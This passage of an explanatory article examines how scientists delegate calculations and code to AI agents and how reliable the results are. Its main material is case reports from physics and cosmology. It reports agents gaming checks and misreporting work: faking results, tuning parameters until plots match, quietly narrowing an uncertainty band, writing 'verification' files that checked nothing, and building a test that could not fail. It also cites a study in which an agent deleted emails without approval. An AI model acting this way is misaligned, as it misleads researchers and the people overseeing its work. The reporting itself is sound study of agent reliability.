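# How Scientists Delegate Analysis to AI Agents, and How Reliable the Results Are

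## What it means to hand an analysis to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands, writes files and uses other tools in a loop to pursue a task. *AI Agents in Science* (DeBonis, 2026) distinguishes agents, which plan and carry out work that takes many steps, from chatbots, which may use the same kind of model but only answer in text. Since late 2025, physicists, astronomers, biologists and other researchers have given agents whole calculations, codebases and data analyses to work on alone for hours or days. Harvard Physics' *Links*, a page that collects such projects, includes a particle-physics calculation by Matt Schwartz that took 270 separate runs of an agent.

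A model by itself produces only text. The software that gives it tools, files and permissions is called a harness. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses. Scientists who say they "used Claude Code" mean that they used a model and a harness together.

### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a physicist has two files of detector counts. The first has one row per minute for four hours, recorded from a sample of fluorine-18, a radioactive isotope with a half-life of about 110 minutes. The second holds the background, the counts with no sample present. The physicist asks an AI agent to subtract the background, fit an exponential decay with each point weighted by its counting error, and give the half-life with its uncertainty.

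Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out what a harness does with a request like this. It puts together a prompt: standing instructions, a list of the tools available, a note on the working directory, and the request itself. The model replies either with a final message or with a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. This goes on until the model replies without asking for a tool. For the half-life, the steps might be these:

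1. The model asks to see the first lines of both files, and the harness adds them to the prompt.
2. The model writes a script that loads the data, subtracts the background and fits the curve.
3. It asks to run the script. The output is an error message, because nine of the 240 rows have no count in them.
4. It edits the script to skip those rows and runs it again. The output is now 110.6 ± 1.9 minutes.
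5. It sends a final message: the half-life is 110.6 ± 1.9 minutes, consistent with fluorine-18.

Skipping nine empty rows is probably harmless here, but it is still a scientific decision. The agent made it alone and left it out of the final message, so the physicist would have to open the script to find it. Thomas Manandhar-Richardson, a social scientist who moved all his research work to agents in October 2025, warns of agents that drop empty rows or fill them with zeros without notice, in a diary linked from Harvard Physics' page.

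### Why long work is harder

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The window has to hold both the prompt and the reply. The prompt contains the conversation so far, so every file the agent has opened and every error message takes up room. The half-life fit might need a few thousand tokens. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) put an average run on two long software and machine-learning benchmarks at several hundred thousand. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model they tested, has a window of 400,000 tokens. Claude Fable 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 each have a window of a million, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. A larger window helps only up to a point, because models recall details less accurately as the window fills.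 Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect "context rot".

Then there is the break between sessions. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* each new one begins without the conversation history of those before it. An agent that spent Monday discovering that a fitting routine fails on these data may try the same routine on Tuesday, unless it finds a note about Monday in a file. (A user can also reopen an old session, which brings back its history along with its length.)

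When the context window fills up during a session, the harness usually performs compaction. It uses a model to summarise the work so far, discards the old text and continues from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session.

Salle and colleagues measured how many instructions are lost in summaries. One of their tasks came with three rules against cheating, stated once at the start. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions. Summaries omitted 6% of the instructions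 about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

That pattern is awkward for science, because a protocol consists largely of instructions about how to work, such as how to weight the points and not to exclude any by eye. The loss may not show in the results. When Salle and colleagues forced more frequent compaction on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, their scores hardly changed, because an agent can reread its own files to find out where it had got to. GPT-5.3-Codex did do worse on one benchmark, scoring about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with early compaction. The effects also vary with the kind of task. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), repeated compaction worsened agents' performance on search tasks but improved it on coding tasks.

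The missing rules cannot explain the cheating in Salle and colleagues' runs, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether losing an instruction changes what an agent does. An agent was told to suggest emails for deletion and to delete nothing until told to. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced that number to 13. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model well behind the leading ones, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

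The usual remedies store important information outside the conversation or add an outside check. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes all of them in an account of a multi-day cosmology project.

- An instruction file is a standing document of goals and rules that the agent reads in every session. In Claude Code its name is CLAUDE.md, and by Anthropic's glossary the harness rereads the project's main one from disk after each compaction, so the rules in it outlast any summary.
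- A progress file is a running log of what the agent did, what failed and why. It carries memory from one session to the next.
- A test oracle is a trusted source of correct outputs, such as an established code, against which the agent tests its work.
- A relaunch loop, also known as a Ralph loop, is a script that restarts an agent when it says it has finished and asks whether the task is really complete.
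- A subagent is a further agent that the main one starts for a single piece of work. It has its own context window and hands back only a summary.

*SciΠvot* (2026), which concerns the scientific judgment of research agents, warns that models follow instructions less reliably as their number grows, so a lab can't simply add a rule to the instruction file for every mistake it has seen.

### Who decides what

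Scientists can supervise the same model and harness to very different degrees. In supervised delegation, the scientist reviews each step or stage before the agent continues. Mishra-Sharma wrote in March 2026 that most scientists who use agents work this way, "on a tight leash". In gated delegation, the agent works alone up to a fixed point, where a human must approve the next stage. In an unattended run, the agent works from first instruction to final output with no human input.

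| Decision | Supervised | Gated | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What question to answer | Scientist | Scientist | Scientist, in the first instruction |
| What to do next | Agent proposes, scientist approves or corrects | Agent, until the gate | Agent |
| How to get past an error | Agent, with a human review soon after | Agent, until the gate | Agent |
| Whether a stage is sound enough to build on | Scientist, every time | Scientist, at the gates | Agent |
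| Whether to believe the result | Scientist, having seen the steps | Scientist, having seen the stages | Scientist, from the output and any logs |

In the half-life example, a physicist supervising the agent would see the nine empty rows when the error message appeared. If the physicist instead reviewed the work at a gate between the fit and the write-up, they would see the rows only by reading the script.

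*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes a gate of this kind in Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans. The "commitment gate" sits between the plan and its execution. In interactive mode, the researcher approves, modifies or rejects the plan. In one sample record, the plan is blocked because a required safeguard for splitting the data is missing. The same record includes a warning about an unsettled preprocessing choice, with a requirement to run the analysis both ways or add a caveat. The platform also has a "bounded autonomous" mode, in which a critic program or a preset policy decides. By the definitions used here, such a run is unattended, since no human approves anything.

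Claude Code has a manual mode that asks for permission before each file edit or command, and an automatic mode in which a second model blocks risky actions instead. Both guard against damage to files and systems, but neither is a scientific check, since a command that fits the wrong curve can still be safe to run.

Several surveys rank whole systems by level of autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has a level for "human-verified, AI-executed" work, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels based on how much humans intervene. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) records who takes the initiative separately from who judges the evidence, because a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. Separating the two seems better for reading a report of an agent's work, since one word such as "autonomous" can cover quite different divisions of labour.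 *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) recommends that researchers state which decisions require review and how a human's intervention changes the work.

Scientists also spend time preparing a run and checking its result. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) observes that reports on automated laboratories can hide this labour if they give only the unattended time. Mishra-Sharma advises scientists to spend most of their time on the instructions.

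A supervisor with a doctoral student faces much the same problem, and few supervisors check everything. They look at plots in a weekly meeting, ask why the student chose a particular cut, and have the student redo whatever looks odd. In supervised delegation, the same kind of review happens within minutes. A gate is more like approving an analysis plan before the student may look at the real data, and an unattended run is like receiving a finished thesis chapter from a student the supervisor hasn't seen since the first day.

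Mishra-Sharma compares the agent's log of changes to the notes of "a fast, hyper-literal postdoc". But a postdoc who says "yes, I checked the background" usually remembers doing it. An agent in a new session has only the files, and after compaction it has a summary of its earlier work, so its answer can be no more reliable than those records. An agent can also write more code overnight than a supervisor can read in a week. *SciΠvot* notes that human scientists still diagnose the scientific errors and steer the experiments, but that frequent intervention limits how many projects one person can supervise. Supervisors are therefore under pressure to review less often.

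### Four ways a result can be unreliable

A reviewer who checks only whether the number is right will miss a lot. The examples below are all invented and use the half-life request again.

- A wrong answer. Invented example: the agent reports 158 minutes, because it gave the mean lifetime in place of the half-life.
- A right answer for the wrong reason. Invented example: the agent reports 110 minutes because the fit failed and the routine returned its starting guess, which was the textbook value.
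- A silent deviation, which is a change to the specified procedure that the agent does not report. Invented example: the weighted fit will not converge, so the agent gives every point equal weight and doesn't mention it.
- A false report of what was done. Invented example: the final message says that the agent repeated the fit on each half of the data, and the session log contains no such run.

Two common special cases are tuned corrections and false verifications. A tuned correction, or fudge factor, is a number that the agent adjusts until a test passes, without deriving it, so it produces right answers for the wrong reason. A false verification is the agent's claim to have checked something when it ran no check, or ran one that could not have shown an error.

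The four problems can occur together, and they call for different checks. Comparison with the published half-life immediately exposes the 158 minutes, but it misses the failed fit, whose result matches the published value exactly. A run on simulated data with a half-life of 60 minutes would expose the failed fit, since the routine would still return 110. Someone has to compare the script with the original request to find the equal weights, and read the log to find the invented check. Claude Code keeps a log of every message, tool use and result, though few people will want to read it through after a run of several days. The nine empty rows are a borderline case. The request included no rule for them, so the agent broke no instruction when it chose how to handle them, but a careful student would have mentioned the choice.

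### What different kinds of evidence can show

A scientist's case report can show how a failure arose and how it was found. It cannot give a failure rate, because people choose which projects to write up. Comparisons, in which several agents or runs do the same analysis, show how much the results vary. Benchmarks do give rates, but on tasks that their builders chose, often because the answer was already known, and an answer key mostly catches wrong answers. Audits of open-ended research cover work that has no answer key and depend on the reviewers' judgment. Tests of agents as checkers measure how many errors the agents find in others' work and how many false alarms they raise. Surveys and interviews are evidence of habits and opinions, but a scientist who is confident in an agent's output may be wrong.

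All of this evidence ages quickly. The leading models of December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and Gemini 4 Carbon (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Mishra-Sharma's project used Claude Opus 4.6, which is several releases older. Fixes for a model's weaknesses can also become outdated as models improve, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes how engineers changed the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit.

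## Case reports from theoretical physics

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a complete research calculation in Claude Code. He published the resulting paper in January 2026 and an essay about the process, *Vibe physics: The AI grad student*, in March. In the essay, he is enthusiastic about the method and unusually specific about the agent's mistakes.

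### The problem

When an electron and a positron annihilate at high energy, they often produce quarks and gluons, which fly apart as narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter describes the shape of this debris on a scale from 0, when everything flies out along one line, to 1, when the debris spreads evenly in all directions. With three particles, the maximum is 3/4, which occurs when they share the energy equally and separate at 120 degrees, so any higher value requires at least a fourth particle.

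At the lowest order of approximation, the predicted curve still has a finite height at that limit of 3/4 and then drops straight to zero. The next order fills in the region above 3/4, but with terms such as ln²(C − 3/4), which grow without limit as C falls towards 3/4 and produce an infinite spike that no detector would record. Similar logarithms appear at every further order, and theorists can add up the largest of them to all orders, a procedure called resummation. This turns the step and the spike into a smooth slope, the Sudakov shoulder. Catani and Webber did this in 1997 at the lowest level of accuracy, and Schwartz wanted to extend it to the next level.

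The starting point is a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate pieces:

hard function ⊗ three jet functions ⊗ soft function

The hard function describes the high-energy production of the three particles, each jet function describes how one of them turns into a spray of particles, and the soft function describes low-energy radiation. The symbol ⊗ means that these functions combine through an integral. Every later result in the paper depends on this formula.

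Schwartz picked the problem because it resembled a project for a second-year graduate student, with established methods and a clear endpoint. He was confident that he could do it himself and check each step. He had also co-written the same kind of resummation for two related quantities, thrust and heavy jet mass, which gave Claude a close example that helped it but later misled it.

### How he ran it

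He first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude Code text prompts, without editing any files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in work by GPT or Gemini if those models had also received only text.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each drafted a plan, and the models merged the drafts. Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages, from kinematics to documentation. It wrote one file for each task and one summary for each stage, read its last summary before starting a new task, and revised the plan as it went. Schwartz found this tree-structured progress file enormously helpful. The first pass through the stages, which left the numerical work for later, took about two and a half hours. By the end of the third day, Claude had finished 65 tasks and a 20-page draft.

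According to Anthropic's *vibe physics* page, the 270 sessions produced 110 drafts and used about 36 million tokens (27.5 million in and 8.6 million out), about 40 hours of computing and 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time. The page also lists 51,248 messages. That would be about one every four seconds of his supervision, so most of them must have been between the agent and its tools.

### What went wrong

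Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice." He could tell from the files that numbers had changed and that claimed checks were empty, but not what Claude's motive was. Claude sometimes accepted the accusation ("I cheated!"), but Schwartz also found that under pressure it would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want, so its confessions are poor evidence of why it acted as it did.

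In the earliest failure, which was easy to spot, Claude announced that it was ready for Stage 2 after seven of the 14 tasks in Stage 1. Schwartz, who had the numbered plan, pointed out the missing tasks. He later caught Claude merging two tasks into one. When Claude began turning its notes into a paper, it kept leaving out results, so he told it to go through the task files one by one before each new section. These checks often revealed formulas in the draft that differed from the notes.

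Claude had compared its formulas with EVENT2, an old Fortran program that simulates collisions, and after some trouble with factors of two the agreement looked excellent. By 22 December the draft looked professional. Schwartz read it and questioned a term containing ln 3, and Claude answered that it had been "just masking the problem". As Schwartz dug further, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match when it should have been looking for the errors. In the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), the jet functions and the soft function each contribute a ln 3, and the two cancel exactly in the coefficient that the simulation tests. A leftover ln 3 therefore indicates an error in an earlier ingredient, and adjusting a parameter would make the plot match without correcting that error.

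The next problem was in the uncertainty band. Theorists estimate the effect of the orders they have not calculated by varying arbitrary energy scales and seeing how far the curve moves. Schwartz had asked for variations of the hard, jet and soft scales. Claude dropped the hard variation because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then, asking Claude to double-check had stopped turning up errors. Schwartz doesn't say what exposed the changes, only that the plots were "too good". This unreported deviation seems to me the worst of the set for readers, who rely on the band to judge how far to trust the curve. The published band comes from 495 combinations of settings, including five values of the hard scale, and is about ±15–20% wide near the shoulder.

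The factorization formula was also wrong, and Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural. Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. For thrust and heavy jet mass, a jet function needs to measure only the jet's mass. Near C = 3/4, however, the C-parameter changes only with motion out of the plane of the three jets. If a jet of mass m splits at an angle φ to that plane, C shifts in proportion to m² sin²φ. A split within the plane therefore adds nothing, which requires a new jet function. Schwartz took hours to work out that this was the problem. He then told Claude that its collinear sector (the part describing the jets) was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and recalculated what followed.

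The draft's soft function had a related flaw. It relied on a claim, given without derivation, that soft radiation shifts C in proportion to its energy. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong, so he had Claude start from scratch. Claude found that the shift depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane, and GPT solved the resulting integral.

Two of the failures involved checks. Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas reduced correctly to the known lower-order result, and it produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. He discovered this by reading the documents, and Claude then agreed that they verified nothing. In the code, Claude had replaced the full resummation formula with a shortcut that multiplied the lower-order result by a suppression factor. A standard test is to switch resummation off and see whether the code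 reproduces the lower-order curve. With the shortcut, switching resummation off sets the factor to 1, so the code always reproduces the curve and the test cannot fail. Finding the cause took hours of debugging.

Claude also made many smaller errors. It kept reverting to textbook conventions, even after Schwartz had made it write down the ones he was using. The draft contained forgotten sections, repetitions and guesses presented as derivations, which he removed by going through it section by section.

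Some slips remained in the version of the paper dated 7 January. The main text gives the product of two jet directions as 3, while an appendix gives 3/2, which follows from the paper's own definitions. In the derivation of the ln² term's size, one equation implies a coefficient twice as large as the one stated two equations later. The stated value is right, since it agrees with Catani and Webber, but the written steps do not produce it. Neither slip necessarily affected the plotted curve.

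### The countermeasures and their limits

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in more detail than the paper needed, then had GPT and Gemini check the work. The models caught each other's errors, and he took agreement among all three as a good sign. But they sometimes made the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that a calculation is correct. Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms, and none of them could correctly apply MS-bar subtraction, the standard recipe for removing infinities, or handle a stray log(4π).

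Claude also tended to stop looking after it found one error, so he kept telling it to "check again" until it found nothing new. This turned up more mistakes, but Claude had stopped finding any while the factorization formula was still wrong.

In the instruction file, he banned phrases such as "this becomes" and "for consistency", which Claude had used to skip steps. He instructed Claude to show the calculation or say "I don't know". He reports that instructions like these helped a little, but not enough.

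The field's standard cross-checks did better. One is renormalization group invariance. The split into hard, jet and soft pieces involves an arbitrary scale, and the scale dependence of the pieces has to cancel because the physical prediction cannot depend on it. Another is to expand the resummed formula and compare it with the fixed-order calculation. Every such check exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude did each in about five minutes, while Schwartz thinks a student new to the checks might need two weeks. However, Claude did not propose the checks, and Schwartz had to guide it through them.

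Other theorists are building some of these safeguards into software. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a framework that splits a long derivation into parts, verifies the intermediate algebra and records every assumption, which might help keep conventions consistent. The paper does not claim that the framework can certify a result as correct, and correct algebra would not have fixed a calculation that began from another system's formula.

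### Ten times faster?

Schwartz says that the method sped up his own research tenfold. The project took two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student. By those estimates, it was roughly 6 to 11 times faster than working alone and 26 to 52 times faster than working with a student.

Nobody did the same calculation without AI for comparison. The estimate also depends on how many hours of work a month represents. He spent 50 to 60 hours supervising, or 25 to 30 hours a week. A professor working alone might give such a project ten hours a week, which would be 130 to 220 hours over three to five months. On that assumption, he cut his own hours by a factor of two to four, and the rest of the gain was in finishing sooner. His rules added to his hours, because he could have fixed some things faster by editing a file than by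 describing the change in words.

Schwartz writes that he now runs four or five projects at a time, has moved on to more ambitious problems, and fails at most of them. His tenfold figure is an experienced physicist's impression from one successful project.

### Other theorists' reports

David Shih, a physicist at Rutgers, divided the labour in much the same way. In *Learning to Unscramble* (2026), he states that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did all the hands-on work under his supervision, from writing code to making plots, and contributed significantly to the text. The project trained a neural network to simplify long formulas. Shih scrambled simple expressions with known mathematical moves, recorded the moves and taught the network to reverse them. Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence* compares this to solving a Rubik's Cube and quotes him describing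 a nearly perfect success rate. Because each scrambled formula began as a simple one, a failure to simplify it is easy to see, which makes this task safer to delegate than deriving a new factorization formula.

According to the university's article, Claude made mistakes and sometimes repeated them, so Shih had to check its work carefully. The article doesn't list the mistakes. Shih used the same method in April for *Learning to Unscramble Feynman Loop Integrals with SAILIR* (2026) and had three other researchers comment on the draft.

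Physicists calculate the odds of a particle collision from quantities called amplitudes. Textbooks show that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude for gluons vanishes when exactly one of them spins the opposite way to the rest, at least for generic momenta. In a collaboration with OpenAI, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) found in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that this amplitude is nonzero for special arrangements of the momenta. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites this as confirming an earlier conjecture. According to Schwartz's second-hand account, a non-public version of GPT did one hard technical calculation for the paper "rather autonomously". Such work involves simplifications like one in a sequel, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), where a five-particle expression with 44 terms simplifies,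 in one region, to a product of three short factors.

*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (Fleming, Hackett and colleagues, 2026) classes all three projects as the work of a "supervised research assistant". That is a fair description of each project as a whole, but an agent can evidently carry out a step of a supervised project largely by itself.

By the autumn, newer models were doing more than single steps. In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theorist, challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in his old field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because it needed a lot of computation, since nobody can tell in advance how hard a new idea will be to find. He suggested, among other problems, a nine-loop amplitude in a simplified theory that physicists use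 as a testing ground. Each loop adds a layer of correction, and the human record, set in 2023, was eight loops.

Anthropic's physicists gave Claude Fable 5.1 a one-sentence description of the problem, a nine-loop scattering amplitude calculation, then asked only for progress reports every few hours. Claude used an existing method that starts with all the candidate functions and eliminates those that break physical rules. According to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, which agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. Each route cost $1,000 to $2,000. Lance Dixon, a leader of the earlier eight-loop work, independently verified the answer.

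This run was nearly unattended, and it solved a problem that people had not solved. It also had safeguards that Schwartz lacked in December: a method already proven at lower loops, two routes to compare, and an outside expert with a way to test the answer. The choice of problem helped too, because Anthropic's team had first asked Claude which problem it was most likely to solve. The result shows what an agent can now do when the checking is this strong. It doesn't show whether a current model would still borrow the wrong jet function, and the cleanest test of that would be to give one Schwartz's original single prompt.

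Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, worked outside his usual field in an October 2026 paper that uses GPT-6 Astra to extend a 1998 method for putting chiral fermions, particles whose left- and right-handed forms behave differently, on a lattice of points. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit notes that Craig had apparently never written about lattice theory. Craig proposed the strategy and refined it with Astra and outside experts. Astra led the proof and carried out the tests that Craig and his colleagues proposed, including verification in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. Craig relied more on colleagues and formal proof than Schwartz, whose main safeguard was his own mastery of the subject. Formal proof can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but it can't settle whether it is the theorem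 physicists need.

### The argument over "vibe physics"

The phrase "vibe physics" predates Schwartz's use of it. In *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, an August 2025 post on the blog 4 gravitons, von Hippel wrote about people, most prominently tech entrepreneurs, who claimed to do it by chatting with a model. He thought they had the roles backwards, because they supplied the hunches and let the AI check them, when AI was good at hunches and "awful at checking things". Schwartz used the name for something different, an expert checking an agent's work, and his experience with Claude's verification documents supports von Hippel's complaint about AI checking. Von Hippel's other complaint has held up poorly. He doubted that a model could do serious mathematics without calling on other software, and thought that in that case one might as well use the software directly. Agents now write and run that software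 themselves, and a year after the post one of them met a challenge he had set.

In a blog post, *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), Douglas Natelson pointed out that Schwartz is not exactly unbiased, since his essay appears on Anthropic's website and he recommends paying for a subscription. (Anthropic also published von Hippel's account of the nine-loop result.) Natelson found no discussion of financial cost, energy use or environmental impact. He also thought that the tools work best on well-studied problems, and mentioned a colleague who had found them much less effective on little-studied problems in higher dimensions. A commenter on the post asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before one worked, and complained about the constant corrections.

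Schwartz already concedes part of this in his essay. He deliberately chose a well-explored problem, reasoning that a model that can't manage a project with "training wheels" certainly can't manage an open one. He says of the corrections that he would also have had to check everything in a student's first project, though no student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and called it perfect. He gives no comparable answer about how many problems he tried.

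The disagreement about students is deeper. Natelson objects that university research also exists to educate people. Schwartz acknowledges that fitting curves and debugging plots is one of the main ways graduate students learn, but calls handing it to Claude "a welcome relief". Yet he spotted the error in the factorization formula because he had spent years on calculations of this kind. If students stop doing them, it is not obvious how future physicists will learn to catch such errors. Schwartz expects models to reach the level of a new PhD or postdoc by about March 2027, which would make the question less pressing if he is right. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that his slide at an American Physical Society meeting read: "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." Shih is less sure that machines will take over, and is training his students and postdocs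 to guide agents and check what they produce.

There is more agreement about what the models lack. Schwartz says they lack taste, the sense of which problems are worth the effort. Woit criticises Craig's paper more harshly on the same point, because he thinks it applies enormous firepower to a programme that researchers had largely abandoned for good reason. Skill at calculation is no longer the obvious obstacle, since GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of the research-level problems in *TheoPhysEval* (2026). The paper also asks why agents have led no breakthroughs in the field.

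Woit wants mathematicians who use agents to publish exactly how they used them, including the prompts, as experimenters describe their apparatus. Schwartz's essay comes closer to this than most. The preprint server's rules did not let him list Claude as a co-author, and he accepts full responsibility for the paper's content. Fleming and colleagues would go further and pool records of prompts, code, failures and human corrections from many groups. The pool would include projects that nobody writes an essay about, and with enough projects physicists could begin to estimate how often an agent's calculation goes wrong.

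## Case reports from scientific software tested against a reference code

Schwartz had to judge most of his calculation himself. Checking is easier when a scientist wants a new version of an existing program, because the agent can compare the new version's output with the old one's after every change. Several groups have used agents in this way since early 2026, mostly to make old software differentiable. A differentiable program calculates both its output and how much that output would change if each input changed slightly. A fitting routine can use these derivatives to adjust its parameters in the right direction, so it needs far fewer runs. The old programs are mostly written in Fortran or C and do not supply derivatives, so the agent usually rewrites them in JAX, a Python library that calculates derivatives automatically.

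### A Boltzmann solver in a few days

In March 2026 Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, described how Claude Opus 4.6 had built a differentiable Boltzmann solver. Such a solver predicts how much the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, varies across the sky at each angular scale, given parameters such as the amount of dark matter. It follows photons, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter through the early universe, using equations in which each affects the others. Cosmologists compare the predictions with data from surveys such as Planck to find which parameter values fit. The two standard solvers are CLASS and CAMB.

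The stages of the calculation depend heavily on one another. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a February version of the same account, gives the example of recombination, the period when electrons and nuclei formed atoms. A subtle error there shifts the calculated time at which the light last scattered, and so changes the scale below which the pattern blurs. A wrong final number can therefore come from a mistake several stages earlier. For this reason, Mishra-Sharma preferred one agent working in sequence, with subagents when it needed them, to a large parallel team. The agent could compare intermediate values with those in CLASS to narrow down where the two programs began to disagree.

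He knew the subject only in general terms and could not have written the solver himself in a reasonable time. He and Claude revised the plan together until it seemed satisfactory, then kept it in the instruction file, where Claude could edit it as it worked. The plan was to implement every feature of CLASS, with derivatives throughout, and to match CLASS to 0.1% in the main outputs. He chose 0.1% because CLASS and CAMB typically agree to about that level.

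The progress file held the current status, accuracy tables, known limitations, and failed attempts with the reasons they failed. In one sample entry, Claude had tried the Tsit5 method on equations that were too stiff for it, meaning they mixed very fast and very slow changes, and had switched to Kvaerno5. The February version also recommends telling each new session to read the status and next steps before it writes any code.

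Claude built its own tests from the CLASS source code and ran them continuously. Mishra-Sharma suggests telling the agent to commit (save a labelled version of the code that anyone can return to) after every meaningful unit of work, and to run the tests before each commit. He followed the commits on his phone.

He kept the agent going with a relaunch loop that ended after 20 rounds or when Claude declared that the code met the 0.1% target across the entire parameter range. The loop could make Claude check again, but it relied on Claude's own declaration, so establishing that the code had met the target required the comparison with CLASS.

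After a few days and several restarts, the new solver agreed with CLASS to better than 1% across its various outputs, a looser standard than the one in the plan. Mishra-Sharma says the solver is not production-grade because it does not match CLASS acceptably in some regimes.

He also reports several faults. For a while Claude tested the code at only one set of cosmological parameters, so it would have missed any error that appeared only at other values. It mixed up gauge conventions, different but equivalent ways of describing small ripples in the early universe, and spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Models of that generation also tended to stop early, citing reasons such as the late hour, so he used the loop.

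Other groups have spent months to years on differentiable solvers with only some of CLASS's features, and Mishra-Sharma concludes that agents can do that kind of work in days. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage because it leaves out the time someone would still need to make the solver reliable in every regime. Removing the last fraction of a percent of error is often the slowest part.

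### Fifty-seven sessions on galaxy clustering

Nhat-Minh Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, worked with Mishra-Sharma on the code CLAX. In April 2026 he built an extension, CLAX-PT, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus models. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) reconstructs who solved which problem over 57 sessions and 12 working days.

CLAX-PT is a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. It returns nine power spectra, curves that show how much clustering there is at each scale. Scale is given by the wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller distances. The first approximation, called tree level, treats the growth of structure simply, and the next order adds corrections called loops. Nguyen tested the spectra against those from CLASS-PT, an established C program. An error of even 1% can bias the cosmological parameters that astronomers infer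 from a galaxy survey.

The method resembled Mishra-Sharma's, with a few additions. Tests were written before the code they checked. They printed at most ten lines on success and twenty on failure, with the details in separate log files, to avoid filling the context window. When a bug had several plausible causes, Nguyen started parallel sessions to investigate them. One rule required tests at several sets of cosmological parameters. Another, "no fudge factors", required treating even a failure of 0.2% as a real bug to find.

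Nguyen documented 15 issues. The agent resolved ten alone, most of them slips in copying the method. For example, it had spaced a grid linearly instead of logarithmically, and had stored a matrix row by row when the numerical library expected columns. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the source. Nguyen sped up the fixes for two more by noticing that a result had the wrong magnitude, which comparisons of a curve's shape could not show. The remaining three needed a physicist to redesign part of the code, reject a tuned number, and supply the correct formula to replace it.

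These counts are less certain than they appear. The development log records the fixes but not who proposed them, so the division of credit relies on Nguyen's memory and the agent's review of its own logs. The appendix table marks eleven events as autonomous, but one of them is the introduction of the tuned number, which hardly counts as resolving an issue. Nguyen accepts that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 issues instead of 15. The broad pattern would hold under any of these changes.

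### The wrong structure

The first 24 sessions brought three of the nine spectra to within 1% of CLASS-PT. The other six were wrong by 8% to 86% and stayed wrong for the next 33 sessions.

These six describe clustering as it appears in a survey. Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from Earth also changes the redshift. This distorts the map along the line of sight, so the clustering depends on direction. Cosmologists write it as P(k, μ), where μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, and summarize it with a few curves called multipoles. The monopole is the average over all directions, while the quadrupole and hexadecapole describe how the clustering varies with direction. CLAX-PT calculates all three for both matter and galaxies, which makes six.

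The spectra also contain a faint ripple, left by sound waves in the early universe. Large-scale motions of matter blur it, so the code has to damp it by an exponential factor. Claude's code did the averaging over direction in advance and stored the results as tables of coefficients. That works if the damping is the same in every direction. In a survey it isn't, because the strength of the damping follows

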